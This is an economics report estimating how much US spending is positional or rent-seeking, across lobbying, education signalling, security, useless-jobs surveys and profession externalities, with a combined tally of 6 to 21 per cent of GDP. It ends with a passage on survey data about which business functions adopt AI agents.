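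Such a return is an average, so it doesn't show that spending more would be worthwhile. In Kang's model, doubling a group's spending raises its influence by only about 22 per cent, so the first dollars have the most effect. Each group spends until another dollar would return only a dollar. This resolves much of Tullock's puzzle for energy, although the model assumes that groups behave this way and the ranges around the estimated returns are wide.

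Kang also estimated that 20 per cent of the influence cancelled out on proposals where both sides lobbied. By this measure, if supporters raise a proposal's chances by 2 points and opponents lower them by 8, then 4 of the 10 points, or 40 per cent, offset each other. Kang's figure is low because opponents had much more effect than supporters, perhaps because a proposal must survive every stage in Congress and opponents need to block it at only one.

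Studies that find enormous returns to lobbying usually have a selection problem. Suppose 100 companies each spend $1 million lobbying for a favour worth $100 million, and five of them get it. The winners appear to have made $100 for each dollar spent. Counting the 95 losers reduces this to $5. If four of the five winners would have got the favour anyway, the lobbying produced one extra favour, and the return is $1 for each dollar, so the companies as a group break even.

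Taxes are the best-known case. A 2004 law let American companies bring foreign profits home at a low tax rate. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz, 2009) calculates that 93 companies spent $283 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion, or $220 for each dollar spent. But the law applied to every company with foreign profits, so any one of the 93 would have saved as much if it had left the lobbying to the others. The $220 is therefore a return to the companies as a group, and only if the law would have failed without their lobbying.

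Another 2009 study, *Lobbying and Taxes* by Brian Richter, Krislert Samphantharak and Jeffrey Timmons, followed companies over time and found that 1 per cent more lobbying went with an effective tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower the next year. If lobbying alone caused this, a company that lobbied 10 per cent more would cut its tax rate by 5 to 16 points, which is hard to believe. Arayavechkit, Saffie and Shin (2018) also found lower tax rates among American firms that lobby, but those firms were larger and used more machinery and buildings, which bring tax deductions.

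Using share prices avoids some of these problems, since investors value the same company before and after a change in the law. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* found that, around the passage of the 2007 law that tightened lobbying rules, companies that spent more on lobbying relative to their assets had worse share returns. Investors apparently thought lobbying was profitable, though they may have been wrong about how profitable.

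### The cost of the policies

The damage done by policies that result from lobbying is separate from the money spent on lobbying, and can be far larger. A company that wins a tax break on equipment may keep buying machines it hardly needs while a more productive competitor goes without. In a model by Arayavechkit and colleagues, firms that lobby end up with 5.5 per cent too much capital.

*The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, by Huneeus and Kim, estimates the total effect of such distortions. When politicians move between congressional committees, companies connected to them get more or less from lobbying, for reasons unrelated to how well the companies are run. Huneeus and Kim used these changes to estimate their model and concluded that eliminating lobbying would raise American productivity by 6 per cent. That would be worth nearly $2 trillion a year, almost 400 times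 total spending on lobbying.

The figure comes from one model, and a similar model gives the opposite answer. Choi (2021), in *Lobbying, Trade, and Misallocation*, pointed out that if the most productive firms face the heaviest taxes and restrictions to begin with, lobbying lets them escape and grow. Malkov (2021), discussing Choi's work in *Lobbying, Trade, and Endogenous Misallocation*, gives Choi's estimate that American productivity would be 4 to 7 per cent lower without lobbying. The dispute is over which firms the law held back before they lobbied, and the evidence on that is too weak to settle even whether lobbying is harmful overall.

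Estimates for a single policy need fewer assumptions. In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied the American climate bill of 2009, which passed the House but never became law. They estimated that lobbying cut its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, at an expected cost of $60 billion in climate damage. That is more than 80 times the roughly $700 million that companies and other groups spent on lobbying over the bill. Lobbying by firms that expected to lose from the bill was more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. This fits Kang's result on opponents. The 13-point effect is far larger than Kang's 0.05 points, probably because Kang averaged over hundreds of proposals, most of which had no chance of passing.

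Only part of a favour's value is a loss to the economy. Most of the roughly $1.1 billion a year that the sugar subsidy took from consumers was a transfer to producers. The loss was the smaller amount that came from growing sugar at a higher cost than necessary and from people buying less of it.

### Rent-seeking in the euro area

Konstantinos Angelopoulos, Apostolis Philippopoulos and Vanghelis Vassilatos tried to measure rent-seeking for a whole economy in *The Social Cost of Rent Seeking in Europe* (2009). In their model, households divide their time between productive work and competing for a pool of tax revenue, which represents special transfers and tax privileges. Each household's share depends on its effort relative to everyone else's. They fitted the model to euro-area data for 1980 to 2003 and calculated what fraction of tax revenue people took this way.

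A simplified version with invented numbers shows what such a figure measures. Suppose taxes take 40 per cent of output and households can compete for a tenth of the revenue, a pool equal to 4 per cent of output. A household keeps 60 cents of each dollar it produces at work, so it moves time into the contest until an extra hour there earns as much as an hour's work does after tax. With many identical households, this happens when each spends 6.25 per cent of its working time on the contest. They all get equal shares of the pool, and output is 6.25 per cent lower than if nobody had competed.

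The 4 per cent is the size of the prize as a share of GDP, not what people pay lobbyists. The economy loses more than that, the 6.25 per cent, because an hour of work produces a full dollar for every 60 cents the household keeps. The 6.25 per cent also depends on the assumption that people go on competing until they have used up the full value of the prize. Nobody observed the rent-seeking directly, so the estimate could include other reasons why Europeans produced less than the model would otherwise predict.

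### Lobbying as information

Defenders of lobbying reply that it gives lawmakers information they need. A member of Congress votes on hundreds of subjects with a small staff, and a wind-power company can explain what a new rule would do to its turbines. The amount a group spends may be informative too, since an industry with more at stake has more reason to pay. Nelson made a similar argument about advertisements that contain no facts.

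Esteban and Ray identified a weakness in this argument in *Inequality, Lobbying and Resource Allocation* (2006). Even an honest government that wants to support the most productive industries cannot easily tell whether a group lobbies hard because its case is good or because its members are rich. Clients also seem to pay for contacts as well as information. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office, even though they knew as much about policy as before.

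How useful the information is also depends on whether lawmakers hear from both sides. Supporters and opponents both lobbied on only 31 per cent of the energy proposals in Kang's data, while on 54 per cent only one side did. These figures cover just the four industry groups, and environmental campaigners may have supplied some of the missing arguments. Once both sides have made their case, lawmakers would probably lose little information if both cut their spending equally. When only one side lobbies, a cut might remove facts that nobody else would provide, but it would also reduce lobbying by a group with an incentive to leave out the facts against it.

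## Why can spending not be divided cleanly into positional and useful parts?

Estimates of positional spending range widely, for example from 7 to 28 per cent for households and from 25 to 70 per cent for advertising. Better data would narrow these ranges, but economists with perfect records would still disagree, because the question of how much spending is positional often has more than one right answer.

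### One purchase with two purposes

A house gives a family shelter and, in many towns, priority for a place at a particular school. In *Do Better Schools Matter?* (1999), Sandra Black estimated the price of the school place by comparing house prices on opposite sides of school attendance boundaries in Massachusetts. Parents paid about 2.5 per cent more for a house where the local school's test scores were 5 per cent higher.

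If a school teaches well, some of the premium for a house in its district buys a better education. If its scores are high only because ambitious families crowd into the district, the premium mostly buys a place ahead of others. The rest of the price isn't all for shelter either, since a family may have wanted the fourth bedroom because the neighbours have one.

Asking people about their work can't establish whether it is useful or zero-sum. In Project Syndicate's *The Zero-Sum Economy*, Turner describes a fundraiser who believes in a charity and wins it a larger share of donations. The job feels worthwhile, even if it only diverts money from another charity with an equally committed fundraiser. Job titles can't establish it either, because the same accountant may both pay a manufacturer's suppliers and minimise its tax. Turner quotes an estimate that 17.6 per cent of American jobs are in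 management and administration, but says only that they are likely to involve significant zero-sum activity.

### The average hour and the last hour

Suppose every pupil in a town sits an entrance exam for a fixed number of school places, and every family buys the same amount of tutoring at $50 an hour. Some of what pupils learn stays useful after the exam, but each extra hour adds less useful learning as tutors move from algebra to exam technique.

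| Hours for each pupil | Cost | Lasting value of what the pupil learns | Positional share of the whole cost | Positional share of the last ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $500 | $500 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | $1,000 | $900 | 10% | 20% |
| 30 | $1,500 | $1,050 | 30% | 70% |
| 40 | $2,000 | $1,100 | 45% | 90% |

If each pupil gets 40 hours of tutoring, the positional share is 45 per cent on average and 90 per cent for the last ten hours. The result of the equal-reduction test therefore depends on the size of the cut. If every family gives up ten hours, each saves $500 and loses learning worth $50. If they all halve their tutoring, each saves $1,000 and loses learning worth $200, and if they all stop, each saves $2,000 and loses learning worth $1,100.

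Published estimates also differ in whether they measure a small change in spending or all of it. The 72 per cent figure for statin advertising comes from small changes, while French's estimate for active investing assumes that everyone stops investing actively. Shares measured on the last dollar spent, such as the statin figure and Kurlat's ratios for finance, will usually overstate the waste in a whole industry.

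### Defence that nobody can give up alone

Turner's list of zero-sum jobs includes cyber criminals and the experts companies hire to stop them. Suppose a hospital spends $2 million a year on cyber defence and would lose $10 million a year to extortion without it. Dropping the defence would leave the hospital $8 million a year worse off, but if the criminals stopped, it could save the $2 million and lose nothing. The spending is both positional and necessary, like much police work. Both sides could cut back equally only by agreement, and nobody can make such an agreement with the attackers.

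Protection against crime can also help or harm other potential victims. A visible burglar alarm may send the burglar next door. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police trace stolen cars, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so it makes stealing any car riskier. Ayres and Levitt estimated that buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. Counting all security spending as positional would ignore the difference between shifting crime to others and deterring it.

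### Whose gains to count

Suppose the two mattress firms from the advertising example each cut their prices by $20 to win the other's customers. Each still sells 500 mattresses and earns $10,000 less. The cuts are as futile for the firms as the advertising campaigns were, but buyers gain the $20,000 that the firms lose. An agreement to reverse the cuts would end the firms' arms race, but competition authorities would prosecute it as a cartel.

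The same issue arises with Tullock's firm, which spends $99 to drive out its rivals. If the firm spends the money on price cuts, buyers keep it, at least until the monopoly begins, but if it hires lawyers and lobbyists, their work produces nothing for buyers.

### Final and intermediate spending

A divorce lawyer's fee counts directly toward GDP, but a company's legal bill does not, because GDP leaves out what firms buy to make other things, to avoid counting the same work twice. If two companies spend $40,000 suing each other, the law firms' output rises by $40,000, but the companies' own value added falls by the same amount, so GDP is unchanged and the lawsuit shows up as low productivity. If the companies raise their prices to cover the bill, statisticians record inflation instead of extra output.

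Statisticians also treat security work inconsistently. They count a police officer's salary as final output, but a supermarket guard's wages as a cost of selling groceries. So when economists quote such activities as percentages of GDP, they are comparing their size with GDP, not measuring their share of it. Advertising revenue equals about 1 per cent of world GDP, but most of it is already included in the prices of the products advertised, so it isn't a separate 1 per cent of output.

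### Education as a worked case

Economists have two main explanations for why educated people earn more. The human capital explanation is that school teaches skills that make people more productive. The signalling explanation, which Michael Spence set out in 1973, is that education shows employers who was already able or diligent. If diligent people find it easier to finish a degree, having one is evidence of diligence even if the course taught them nothing.

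In practice, school both teaches skills and sends signals to employers. The equal-reduction test would give a clear result if school did only one of these. If it only taught skills, everyone would be less productive after one year less of it. If it only sent signals, employers would still rank the same people in the same order, and everyone would save a year.

The economist Bryan Caplan, author of *The Case Against Education* (2018), makes the best-known case for signalling. In a debate statement published by Econlib (2018), he estimated that signalling explains 80 per cent of the financial reward to education. He argued that American college graduates earn 73 per cent more than people who stopped at high school, yet adults remember little of what they studied. Anyone can sit in on college lectures without paying, but almost nobody does, because they would not get a diploma. He also estimated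 that people need about three more years of education to get a given job than they did in 1940, though the education they need to do it has barely changed.

Much of Caplan's argument rests on the extra pay that comes with finishing a degree. According to Kejriwal, Li and Totty (2025), in *Ability Bias, Diploma Signaling, or Human Capital?*, the studies he reviewed associate a high-school diploma with 3 to 27 per cent higher wages, and a college degree with 24 to 58 per cent, beyond the effect of the years spent studying. Caplan thinks human capital cannot easily explain the extra pay unless schools withhold useful skills until the final year.

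But learning alone can also produce a large degree premium. In *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable*, Huntington-Klein (2018) simulated a million students who start with the same ability and learn random amounts each year. The university fails the bottom tenth every year, and employers pay each group according to its average ability after studying. Pay rises by 28 per cent for the second year, 31 per cent for the third and 115 per cent for the year that earns the degree. The jump occurs because students who leave early have learned the least, while graduates have passed every year.

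A better test is to compare people who know nearly the same things but differ in whether they have the diploma. *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Martorell and Clark, 2010) compares students in Florida and Texas who barely passed or barely failed the exam for a high-school diploma. The diploma had little effect on earnings, and the results rule out a signalling value above 5 or 6 per cent. This is strong evidence about that diploma, but college degrees may work differently.

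Another test is whether a degree's value fades as employers see how well people work. If a degree only signals ability, its value should fade, but mostly it does not. Huntington-Klein notes that Fabian Lange used this kind of evidence to cap signalling's share at 45 per cent, while Caplan's conservative minimum is 50 per cent. But a lasting premium isn't decisive either, because a degree may get someone a better first job, where they learn skills that keep their pay high.

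Marginal Revolution's *Some dangers in estimating signaling and human capital premia* (2013) discusses whether later income is a return to signalling or to learning. A student must learn to read and write before sending any signal, so the return to signalling would disappear without that learning. When the two parts depend on each other, their shares need not add up to 100 per cent.

Even studies of the same survey give different estimates of how much of the return to education is signalling. Kaymak (2025), in *Quantifying the Signaling Role of Education*, used data on American men from a survey that began in 1979 to compare occupations in which employers discover workers' ability at different speeds. He estimated that an extra year of schooling raises pay by 8.8 per cent, and that signalling accounts for 27 per cent of that increase. Kejriwal and colleagues instead followed people's pay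 as their education changed. They attributed 47 per cent of the apparent return to ability that people had anyway, 39 per cent to signalling and 14 per cent to human capital. If ability is left out, signalling's share of the return is 74 per cent. But they counted the whole effect of holding a degree as signalling, which Huntington-Klein's simulation suggests overstates its share.

Laws that raise the school-leaving age provide another kind of evidence, because they keep people in school who would have left. In *The Returns to Education*, Clark and Nielsen (2026) collected 79 estimates based on such laws and found an average return of 8.2 per cent of earnings for each extra year. They argued that journals had omitted many low and negative results, and that the true return was between 0 and 3 per cent. In a comment on their paper, Lee Crawfurd (2026) applied the standard corrections to the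 same data and got 5 to 6 per cent. Crawfurd's range is more convincing, because nearly all the standard methods support it and Clark and Nielsen's lower figures depend on assuming that a great many negative results are missing.

Neither range shows how much of the return is signalling. An extra compulsory year may teach people something, but it also makes students who would have left early look like those who would have stayed anyway, so employers may pay them more. The laws also mainly affect students who were about to drop out. *Schooling as Human Capital or a Signal* gives more direct evidence for human capital. It reports that, in two surveys, years of schooling consistently raised earnings, while a person's rank in schooling among people of the same age rarely did.

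Most specialists put signalling's share well below Caplan's estimate. In a draft chapter published by Econlib (2013), he acknowledged that very few labour economists would accept anything near 80 per cent. Michael McPherson, a former president of the Spencer Foundation, wrote in a 2018 review of *The Case against Education* that he and most economists he knows would say 20 to 25 per cent, though he wondered what the figure measures. He cited Theodore Schultz's finding that educated farmers did better than others once farming technology began to change. Signalling can't explain that difference, because a diploma doesn't itself make crops grow better.

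Kaymak also ran a simulation that comes close to an equal-reduction test. When he halved the strength of the signalling motive, average schooling fell from 13.1 to 10.5 years. In log points, which are close to percentages here, workers lost 17 points of yearly productivity, gained 1.2 from longer careers and saved 21.2 in the cost of schooling, for a net gain of 5.4. Society lost about 75 cents of output for each dollar saved, so roughly a quarter of the schooling removed was positional.

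Even a perfect split of the returns to education between signalling and human capital would not separate waste from useful work. Huntington-Klein points out that signals can raise output by matching people to jobs that suit them, and that skills can reduce output if graduates use them for rent-seeking. An excellent law school, for example, may only make lawsuits more expensive for both sides.

Signalling plausibly accounts for 20 to 50 per cent of the extra pay that education brings. The higher estimates rely heavily on treating the degree premium as signalling. The range does not apply directly to school budgets, which also pay for looking after children while their parents work.

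### What the equal-reduction test can settle

The test is most reliable in extreme cases, such as the race for trading speed, which clearly fails, and research, which clearly passes. Changing the size of the cut or whose gains count is unlikely to reverse either result.

For most other spending, the answer depends on the size of the cut, whether the sides include attackers and buyers, and how long researchers wait for the effects. A cut in legal work or investment research might do little harm in the first year, because deterrence and accurate share prices would take time to erode. Researchers hardly ever see every side cut at once, so they have to infer the result from partial changes, such as a state's ban on advertising or a new school-leaving age. The test also cannot show whether one hospital or one family should stop spending on its own.

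Such estimates should therefore be ranges, with the assumption behind each end stated. In the tutoring example, the average share is exactly 45 per cent and the share for the last ten hours is exactly 90 per cent. A larger sample of pupils would not bring these figures closer together, and their midpoint, 67.5 per cent, measures neither share. A government considering a small tax on tutoring needs the 90 per cent figure, while one that wants to know how much of the total cost is not matched by lasting learning needs the 45 per cent figure.

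## What share of the economy do the estimates add up to?

Several economists have directly estimated how much of a whole economy goes to fighting over income, rather than adding up separate industries. For the United States, their estimates range from under 1 per cent of national income to nearly half, mostly because they disagree about what to count.

### Judging waste by the size of the prize

One method is to value the favours a government hands out and assume that people spend about as much to get them. Krueger valued India's import licences, rationed credit and other controlled goods in 1964 at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 per cent of national income. Import licences made up 70 per cent of the 14.6 billion.

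For Turkey, Krueger used a sample of goods imported in 1968. They cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and landing charges, and wholesalers sold them for 3,568 million. Krueger allowed wholesalers a 50 per cent markup on the landed cost and took the remaining 1,404 million, or 2.57 times the price on arrival, as the value of the import licences. Imports were 6 per cent of national income, so the licences were worth about 15 per cent of it. A markup of 100 per cent would halve that estimate to about 7.5 per cent.

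Both figures are the value of the prize. Krueger expected people to compete for prizes that large, but had no measure of what they spent. Later writers often treated the value of the prize as the amount spent, and Tollison describes the Indian figure as output "wasted in rent seeking". Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) points out that 7.3 per cent is only an upper limit on rent-seeking, though it attributes the figure to Turkey instead of India. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, also assumed that the cost of seeking favours equals their value. They included controls on capital, goods and labour markets as well as trade, and estimated the total cost at 30 to 45 per cent of India's national product.

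Richard Posner applied the idea to the United States in 1975. In his model, ten firms competing for a privilege worth $100,000 spend $10,000 each, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. According to Tollison, Posner estimated that monopolies created by regulation cost as much as 3 per cent of national product. Keith Cowling and Dennis Mueller got much higher figures in *The Social Costs of Monopoly Power* (1978), up to about 13 per cent of corporate output in the United States and 7 per cent in Britain. Hillman and Ursprung explain in *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (2016) that Cowling and Mueller counted private firms' advertising as rent-seeking, although some of it informs buyers.

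All these estimates assume that contestants spend the whole prize, and this is their main fault. Two contestants in Tullock's raffle together spend only half of it. *Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs* (del Rosal, 2019) reviewed the studies that tested the assumption and concluded that dissipation of the prize is "far from complete". One reason is that the people who grant favours would rather receive something useful. An official gains nothing when a manufacturer builds an idle factory to qualify for a licence, but gains from a bribe, which is a transfer. Tollison cites an argument by William Dougan and Edward Snyder that this pressure to turn waste into transfers is strong. If they are right, the cost of rent-seeking could be close to zero.

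The size of the prize can also understate the damage. Hillman and Ursprung borrow an example from Tullock, in which a government wants to reward bus drivers without voters noticing. Instead of raising their pay, it subsidises bus routes that hardly anyone uses, which increases the demand for drivers. The drivers compete only for their extra income, while taxpayers also pay for the nearly empty buses.

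### Adding up jobs and bills

A second method starts from spending instead of prizes. Laband and Sophocleus published what they called first estimates in *The social cost of rent-seeking* (1988), which appeared in *Public Choice*. Tullock, the journal's editor, added a note admitting that the approach had obvious weaknesses and asking whether readers could do better.

*An Estimate of Resource Expenditures on Transfer Activity in the United States* (Laband and Sophocleus, 1992) adds up what Americans spent in 1985 on taking income from others or preventing others from taking theirs. The total was nearly $1 trillion, about a quarter of that year's national product of just over $4 trillion, though Tollison reports it as almost half. Subtracting the $1 trillion from national product first raises the ratio only to about a third.

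Laband and George McClintock repeated the exercise in *The Transfer Society*, which put the cost at $549 billion in 1997, or about 6 per cent of GDP. This total and the earlier one must cover different things, because the United States surely did not become four times less wasteful in 12 years. The book's five largest items were $154 billion of military spending, $92 billion for injury lawsuits, $72 billion for private and institutional security, $51 billion for tax compliance, and $33 billion for police. It also counted items as small as snowmobile locks, at about $3.3 million.

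Edgar Browning rejected nearly all of this in a review for the Independent Institute, an American think tank. He argued that defence and police may be the most valuable things governments provide, and that buying a lock is cheaper than having the police watch every house. Tax paperwork is a real waste, but most people who fill in the forms are obeying the law, not competing for anything. He thought only the $7.5 billion spent on lobbying, about 0.1 per cent of GDP, might count as rent-seeking in Tullock's sense. A favourable review by FEE, a free-market foundation, accepted the total and agreed that the country could produce far more if people respected one another's property.

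The two reviews compare the same spending with different alternatives. Locks would be useless if everybody were honest, but Tollison argues that a lock is wasteful only if a feasible reform would let people do without it, and no such reform exists for most theft. By that standard, total waste is probably small.

Few economists accepted Tullock's invitation to do better, largely because the data don't exist. *Rent Seeking* (2017) notes that people who seek favours often deny it. Hillman and Ursprung add that governments have little reason to collect figures on favours that benefit politicians. Researchers have instead relied on indirect evidence, such as whether a capital city has unusually many lawyers, golf courses and expensive restaurants.

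### Guard labour

In *Guard Labor* (2006), Arjun Jayadev and Samuel Bowles estimated that about a quarter of the American labour force maintained order or protected property instead of producing things. Their definition includes police, prison staff and soldiers, but also supervisors in ordinary firms and unemployed people, on the theory that the fear of unemployment disciplines those who have jobs.

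The share is so large because it includes supervisors and the unemployed. A supervisor who stops staff from slacking may also train them and plan the work, and an unemployed person isn't guarding anything. Only about 2.2 per cent of American workers had jobs in protective services in 2014, according to *Predation, Protection and Productivity* (Besley and Mueller, 2016).

Besley and Mueller used World Bank surveys of more than 140,000 firms in 142 countries, which asked what firms spent on security and what they lost to theft, vandalism and arson. On average, firms spent 1.8 per cent of sales on security and lost about 1 per cent to these crimes. Sixty per cent of firms paid for security but only 25 per cent reported a loss, so the threat of crime imposes costs on many firms that reported no losses.

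They then modelled how much more the same workers would produce without theft. The average loss was 2.6 per cent of output, and in some countries it was around 10 per cent. About two-thirds of the loss came from using workers to guard things instead of making them. The average rose to 4.8 per cent when they allowed for the possibility that theft also discourages managers from trying to improve their firms. These estimates are more reliable than the estimate of a quarter because firms reported the spending directly, but they cover only formal private businesses, not farms, households or the state.

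### Growth and law students

*The Allocation of Talent* (1991), by Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, found that countries where a larger share of students took engineering grew faster, and those where a larger share took law grew more slowly. The proposed explanation is that talented people who become engineers create income, while those who become lawyers mostly redistribute it.

Student numbers are a crude measure of either activity. In much of Europe and Latin America, law is a first degree that many future officials and managers take, but in the United States it is a graduate degree for people who intend to practise. The cause could also run the other way, with students choosing law because a stagnant economy offers them few jobs in industry. Tollison suggests that people may go to court more because churches and families settle fewer disputes, which would make lawyers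 a symptom of the problem. He reports that some regressions of this type imply that lawyers reduce national income by as much as 45 per cent, a figure so large that it casts doubt on the method.

### Asking people whether their jobs are useful

Turner's article for Project Syndicate begins with the anthropologist David Graeber's claim that as much as 30 per cent of all work is "bullshit jobs", which exist because of competition for income and status. Graeber relied partly on a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37 per cent of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world.

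Larger surveys have found lower figures. In *Socially Useless Jobs* (2019), Robert Dur and Max van Lent found that about 8 per cent of some 100,000 workers in 47 countries thought their job was useless to society, and another 17 per cent weren't sure. In *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (2022), Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell found that 4.8 per cent of workers in the European Union rarely or never felt they did useful work in 2015, down from 7.8 per cent in 2005. Refuse collectors and cleaners, whose work Graeber considered essential, were more likely to feel this way than office staff. Soffia and colleagues attributed the feeling largely to bad management.

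American figures are higher. Simon Walo found in *'Bullshit' After All?* (2023) that 19 per cent of workers in a 2015 survey rarely or never felt their job had a positive impact on society. People in finance and sales were more than twice as likely as other workers to say this, even after Walo allowed for differences in working conditions, which partly supports Graeber's view of those occupations.

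The surveys therefore put the share between 5 and 19 per cent, depending on the country and the question. It comes near 30 per cent only if we add the workers in Dur and van Lent's survey who were unsure whether their jobs were useful. The surveys don't test the claim about competition, since a lawyer may feel useful even when their work cancels out another lawyer's.

### Spillovers by profession

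In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015) gathered published estimates of each profession's externality and expressed them as shares of total US income in 2005. The table shows the estimates for the six professions where they found some evidence of an effect.

| Profession | Share of all income earned | Main estimate of externality | Alternative estimates | Evidence |
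|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.3% | −1.4% | None | Cost of active investing |
| Law | 2.1% | −0.2% | None | Growth and law students |
| Management | 12.9% | 0 | −7.7% | Chief executives' pay |
| Engineering | 3.9% | +0.6% | None | Growth and engineering students |
| Teaching | 3.2% | +7.3% | +6.4% | Pay for extra schooling |
| Research | 1.8% | +16.7% | +5.4%, +2.7% | Longer lives from medical research |

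In a draft five months later, the estimates were −1.5 per cent for finance and +20.5 per cent for research. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, averaged the later draft's three research estimates to get +9.7 per cent in *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* It calculated an annual externality per job of −$104,000 in finance, −$31,200 in law and +$950,440 in research. It warned readers not to take these figures literally and thought they were more likely to be too large than too small.

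The finance figure is French's estimate of the cost of trying to beat the market. It is 0.7 per cent of GDP, but it looks twice as large here because Lockwood and colleagues compare it with $6.3 trillion of income, about half of GDP. They counted all of it as waste because an early version of Bai, Philippon and Savov's study had found that share prices were no more informative than in 1960. The published version reversed that result.

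The law figure treats the effect on growth in *The Allocation of Talent* as a single loss of 0.2 per cent. If lawyers slowed growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, income would be about 4 per cent lower after 20 years. The teaching figure rests on the assumption that employers pay educated people more only because school made them more productive. If signalling explains 20 to 50 per cent of the extra pay, the externality of teaching falls from 7.3 per cent to between 2 and 5 per cent. The research figure covers only medicine and counts every other field as zero.

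Lockwood and colleagues assign an externality of zero to real estate, the arts, sales, and medicine other than research, because they found no usable estimate. Sales includes advertising agents, so competition between advertisers adds nothing to the total. The figure for managers affects the total more. If the negative estimate is right, the harmful professions cost 9.3 per cent of income instead of 1.6 per cent.

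In one version of the paper, Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge that the externalities are "currently poorly measured". They also found that a subsidy for research would improve welfare more than 40 times as much as the best income tax, a result that depends heavily on the value of medical research. The estimates are good evidence that research is worth far more than researchers earn, but weak evidence about how much lawyers or bankers take from other people.

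### A combined tally

No published study combines the sector ranges, so this report adds them up in the table below. For each activity in the United States, the table gives its size relative to GDP, the share of it that fails the equal-reduction test, and the product of the two.

| Activity | Size, % of GDP | Share that is positional | Result, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 1.6 | 25–70% | 0.4–1.1 |
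| Litigation | 0.4–1.0 | 50–80% | 0.2–0.8 |
| Trading, underwriting and fund management | 1.7 | 17–91% | 0.3–1.5 |
| Lobbying and elections | 0.03–0.1 | 20–100% | 0–0.1 |
| Schools and universities | 6 | 5–25% | 0.3–1.5 |
| Police and guards | 1.2 | 0–100% | 0–1.2 |
| All of the above | | | 1.2–6.2 |
| Household spending | 68 | 7–22% | 4.8–15.0 |
| Overlap between households and advertising | | | 0 to −0.2 |
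| Total | | | 6–21 |

Some rows need extra assumptions. The higher figure for lobbying and elections is based on the assumption that unrecorded spending is twice as large as the recorded 0.03 per cent. In Kaymak's simulation, about a quarter of the last 2.6 years of schooling was positional. The low figure for education applies that share only to those years, which are a fifth of all schooling, and the high figure applies it to every year. The size of the row for police and guards is the share of workers in protective services (2.2 per cent) multiplied by the share of GDP that goes on pay (about 55 per cent). The low figure is based on Tollison's argument that nobody can feasibly do without them, and the high figure on counting thieves as the other side of a contest, as in Turner's story.

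The upper figure for households was originally 28 per cent of spending, including 16 points for housing. But part of what households spend on housing pays for land, which uses up no resources. If land is two-fifths of the cost of housing, the 16 points fall to about 10 and the upper figure falls to 22 per cent.

Active investing has no separate row because its costs are income for the securities firms in the third row. Political advertising appears only under elections. The overlap row subtracts the advertising already counted in the prices of positional goods.

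The total of 6 to 21 per cent of GDP is roughly $2 trillion to $7 trillion a year. Household spending makes up more than two-thirds of it at either end of the range, so the total is only as reliable as the surveys about imaginary societies. Because those surveys measure the last dollar spent, the true share is probably nearer the bottom of its range. The other six rows, which don't depend on the surveys, add up to between 1.2 and 6.2 per cent of GDP, or about $400 billion to $2 trillion.

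The total reaches either end of its range only if every estimate is wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely if the errors are unrelated. But some of the gap comes from definitions, such as whether to treat thieves as a side. The top of the range is close to the quarter of national product that Laband and Sophocleus found, but only by coincidence, because their total included the armed forces and insurance, which the table omits, and most of the table's total is houses, cars and other household goods.

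The total leaves out three large activities. The United States spends about 3 per cent of GDP on defence, and much of that would be unnecessary if rival countries cut their forces equally, but there is no sector estimate of how much. Management would add nearly 4 per cent of GDP if the negative estimate in Lockwood and colleagues' table were right, though that estimate applies evidence about chief executives to all managers. Research is left out because it passes the equal-reduction test, but half to three-quarters of firms' gain from it comes from rivals, and counting that share as waste would add 1.4 to 2 per cent of GDP.

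## Which business functions are buying AI agents, and how competitive is their work?

AI agents aren't spread across the economy in proportion to each sector's size, so the tally of 6 to 21 per cent of GDP is a poor guide to how much of their work is positional. That depends on which departments use them and what for. Surveys and usage records from 2026 differ on which department uses agents most, largely because some count firms and others count users, messages or tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

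### Counting firms, users and messages

The US Census Bureau asked businesses extra questions about AI between 17 November 2025 and 8 February 2026 (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). Using the answers, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Of those firms, 52 per cent used it in sales and marketing, or about 9 per cent of all American firms, while 45 per cent used it in strategy and business development and 41 per cent in IT. AI use was less common in production, distribution and supply chains, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

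The survey covers every kind of AI, so a bakery that asks a chatbot to word an advertisement counts as much as a bank that runs hundreds of agents. Its results are also hard to compare with earlier years because in November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI in producing goods or services and began asking about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). It asked where their organisations were scaling up agents beyond pilot projects. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the most common answers were IT (12 per cent), knowledge management (organising a company's information, 11 per cent) and software engineering (10 per cent). Manufacturing came last at 3 per cent, and the seven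 other functions fell between 5 and 9 per cent. More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, so the survey is weak evidence about small firms.

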